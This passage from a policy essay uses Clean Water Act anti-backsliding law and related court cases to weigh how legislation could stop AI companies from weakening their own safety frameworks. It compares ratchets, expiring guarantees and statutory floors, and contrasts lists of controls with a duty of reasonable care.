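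EPA at first relied partly on the exception for new information but later dropped that argument. It won under a separate provision that lets officials revise limits for a river that fails its standard, if the new limits fit an overall pollution budget and will bring the river up to standard. The court thought this permit would meet the floor, but it also held that the floor doesn't apply to permits revised this way, even though EPA's manual had called it an "absolute limitation" on backsliding. An AI law should therefore state that its floor applies whichever exception a company uses.

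It wasn't even clear that the plant's nitrogen limit had become looser. The old permit had included temporary limits of 90.1 pounds a day in warm conditions and 135.2 in cool ones, which lasted until the day before the permit expired. The new limit was twice the old final limit but less than half of what the temporary limits had allowed. EPA's appeals board assumed, without deciding, that the change was backsliding. AI companies could create the same confusion by promising a strict safeguard that starts in two years and a weak one until then.

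EPA has had to settle some of these questions itself. Elder's early *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules* described the law's history as conflicting and uncertain, and concluded that a discharger needed to qualify under only one of the law's two sets of exceptions. It also noted that the ban covers limits that haven't yet taken effect, unless someone has challenged them. An AI law would need a similar rule for safeguards that a company has promised for future models. But section 402(o) covers only limits on discharges, and EPA relies on separate regulations to protect other conditions, such as monitoring. An AI law that stopped companies from weakening safeguards but not testing would have the same gap.

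In *Northwest Environmental Advocates v. Department of Environmental Quality* (April 2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals considered what happens when officials replace a broad duty with specific controls. The old permit for a sewage plant in Medford banned any discharge that would "cause or contribute to a violation of water quality standards". The new permit dropped this ban but required the plant to cut its nitrogen by 75% and its phosphorus by 80% between April and October.

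An environmental group called the deletion backsliding. The court disagreed, reasoning that deleting a duty officials had no power to impose didn't weaken the permit. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 that permits can't contain "end-result" duties, which make a discharger responsible for the condition of the river. The court didn't base its decision on a finding that the new permit was stricter overall.

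The broad duty may not have achieved much, since algae had damaged the river while it was in force. But it also covered pollutants that nobody had thought to list. EPA's manual addresses this problem in another example, where officials replace a general limit on toxicity with a limit on the one chemical that caused it. It suggests that they might keep testing for general toxicity, in case something else is poisonous. An AI company that replaced a broad duty with specific controls could likewise keep running the broader tests.

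These cases show how officials and judges apply the exceptions, but not how often dischargers get looser limits or how much cleaner the ban has made rivers. There is some evidence that the ban discourages ambition. NACWA (2017), which represents public wastewater utilities, told EPA that it deters "voluntary or early action" to remove more pollutants, though NACWA was asking for looser rules and gave no figures. *Antibacksliding*, an article on the provision, warns dischargers that they may be agreeing to limits they can't reasonably meet and may not be able to relax.

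The effect would probably be stronger for AI companies. Dischargers can argue with officials about a strict limit, but the officials write the permit. AI companies write their own frameworks, so they could choose weaker promises.

### Milder ratchets

Legislators could copy the water rule and let companies loosen a duty only for listed reasons. The sixfold safety margin that nobody could measure would probably count as a technical mistake. Anthropic's longer testing interval is less clear, because the company came so close to meeting the old deadline. A rival's launch wouldn't be a listed reason. Companies would have less reason to fear making a strong promise, but someone outside the company would have to decide whether each exception applied. This version would therefore need much of the staff and expertise that an approval system needs.

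Another version of the rule would stop a company from loosening the safeguards for a threshold once a model had crossed it, but would still let the company revise its promises about later thresholds. By then the company would have built the safeguards it had to keep and would know what they cost. Anthropic did roughly this by choice when it kept its ASL-3 protections in version 3.0 of its framework. But the rule wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from excluding more insiders from the threats its security standard covers, because it made that edit before it had released a model with ASL-3 safeguards. The rule would also give companies another reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

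A ratchet could also expire. Suppose the invented company had to keep its promise for only a year, and the chance of a costly delay in that year was 10%. Its expected cost would be $40 million, less than the $50 million the strong promise was worth, so it would make the promise. But the company could schedule a risky release for the day after the year ended. Water permits don't have this problem because the limit carries over when the permit expires.

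Under a 2016 law, Minnesota can promise not to tighten a wastewater plant's nitrogen and phosphorus limits for up to 20 years if the plant installs better treatment and accepts a nitrogen limit early, according to the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Regulatory certainty for nutrient removal in wastewater treatment* (2025). An AI law could similarly reward companies that make strong promises early by agreeing not to tighten their requirements for a set time. But even a two-year guarantee would be dangerous if it stopped the state from responding to a much more capable model.

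### A floor beneath a revisable framework

Legislators could instead let companies revise their frameworks freely above a statutory floor, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Suppose the law required the invented company to have at least the classifiers in its weak promise. The company could still make the strong promise and later withdraw it, but it would then fall back to the floor. On the earlier assumptions, this would remove 0.78 points of risk from an average model, or 1.08 if the costly cases were four times as dangerous. Both reductions are larger than those under a ratchet that makes the company retreat to the weak promise, but smaller than those under a strong promise that it can never withdraw.

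This assumes that the company still makes the strong promise. It might instead decide that meeting the legal minimum is enough, and a minimum set too low could make that choice look respectable.

Elected legislators should set the basic duty, since it determines what the state can punish. They could leave specific controls to an agency, which would publish a draft, take comments and revise the controls as evidence changed. The Clean Water Act divides the work in a similar way. EPA sets national standards for industries, and states set quality standards for their own waters, subject to federal approval. A new permit must at least meet the national standards in force when officials write it. Those standards can change, but public bodies make the changes, so a discharger can't lower its own minimum requirements.

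An AI agency would need to move faster than that. It could review the controls every year and issue temporary rules after a serious incident, with an expiry date so that a hurried rule didn't become permanent because nobody revisited it. It should also be able to remove a control that had stopped working, after explaining why in public. If the legal minimum could only get stricter, the agency would have trouble correcting its mistakes, just as a company would if it could only tighten its own framework.

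The floor could be a list of controls, a general duty of reasonable care, or both. A list might require classifiers on every product and two people's approval before anyone can copy a model. With a list, the company knows what to do, and an inspector can check that it's been done before anyone is harmed. But a company can follow the whole list and still ignore a danger that isn't on it, and the list may prevent it from replacing a control with a better one.

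A duty of reasonable care requires the company to do what a careful developer would do with the same knowledge. It covers new dangers without an amendment, but the company can't be sure in advance what a court will expect. If the invented company removed classifiers from its paid product, it would immediately violate the list. Under the duty of care, the state would have to prove that a careful developer would have kept the classifiers, and the company could argue that it had a better safeguard.

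Reasonable care also differs from the end-result duties that the Supreme Court rejected for water permits. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would not breach a duty of care, even if it released a model that caused a catastrophe. The Court's decision was about the Clean Water Act, so it doesn't prevent legislators from creating such a duty for AI. But according to a lawyer who advises dischargers, writing on LexBlog, one of the Court's concerns was that a discharger could be liable even if it had followed all the other clear terms of its permit. AI companies would object to a duty of care for the same reason.

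Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by treating compliance with the list as evidence of care, but not as proof. They would also have to decide how courts should use a company's old promises. If the state could always cite the January framework to show that the July one was careless, the company would again have a reason to promise less in January. But a ban on citing the old framework would deprive the state of some of its best evidence of what the company knew. Courts could admit the old framework as evidence of which risks the company had recognised, without assuming that every safeguard in it was necessary.
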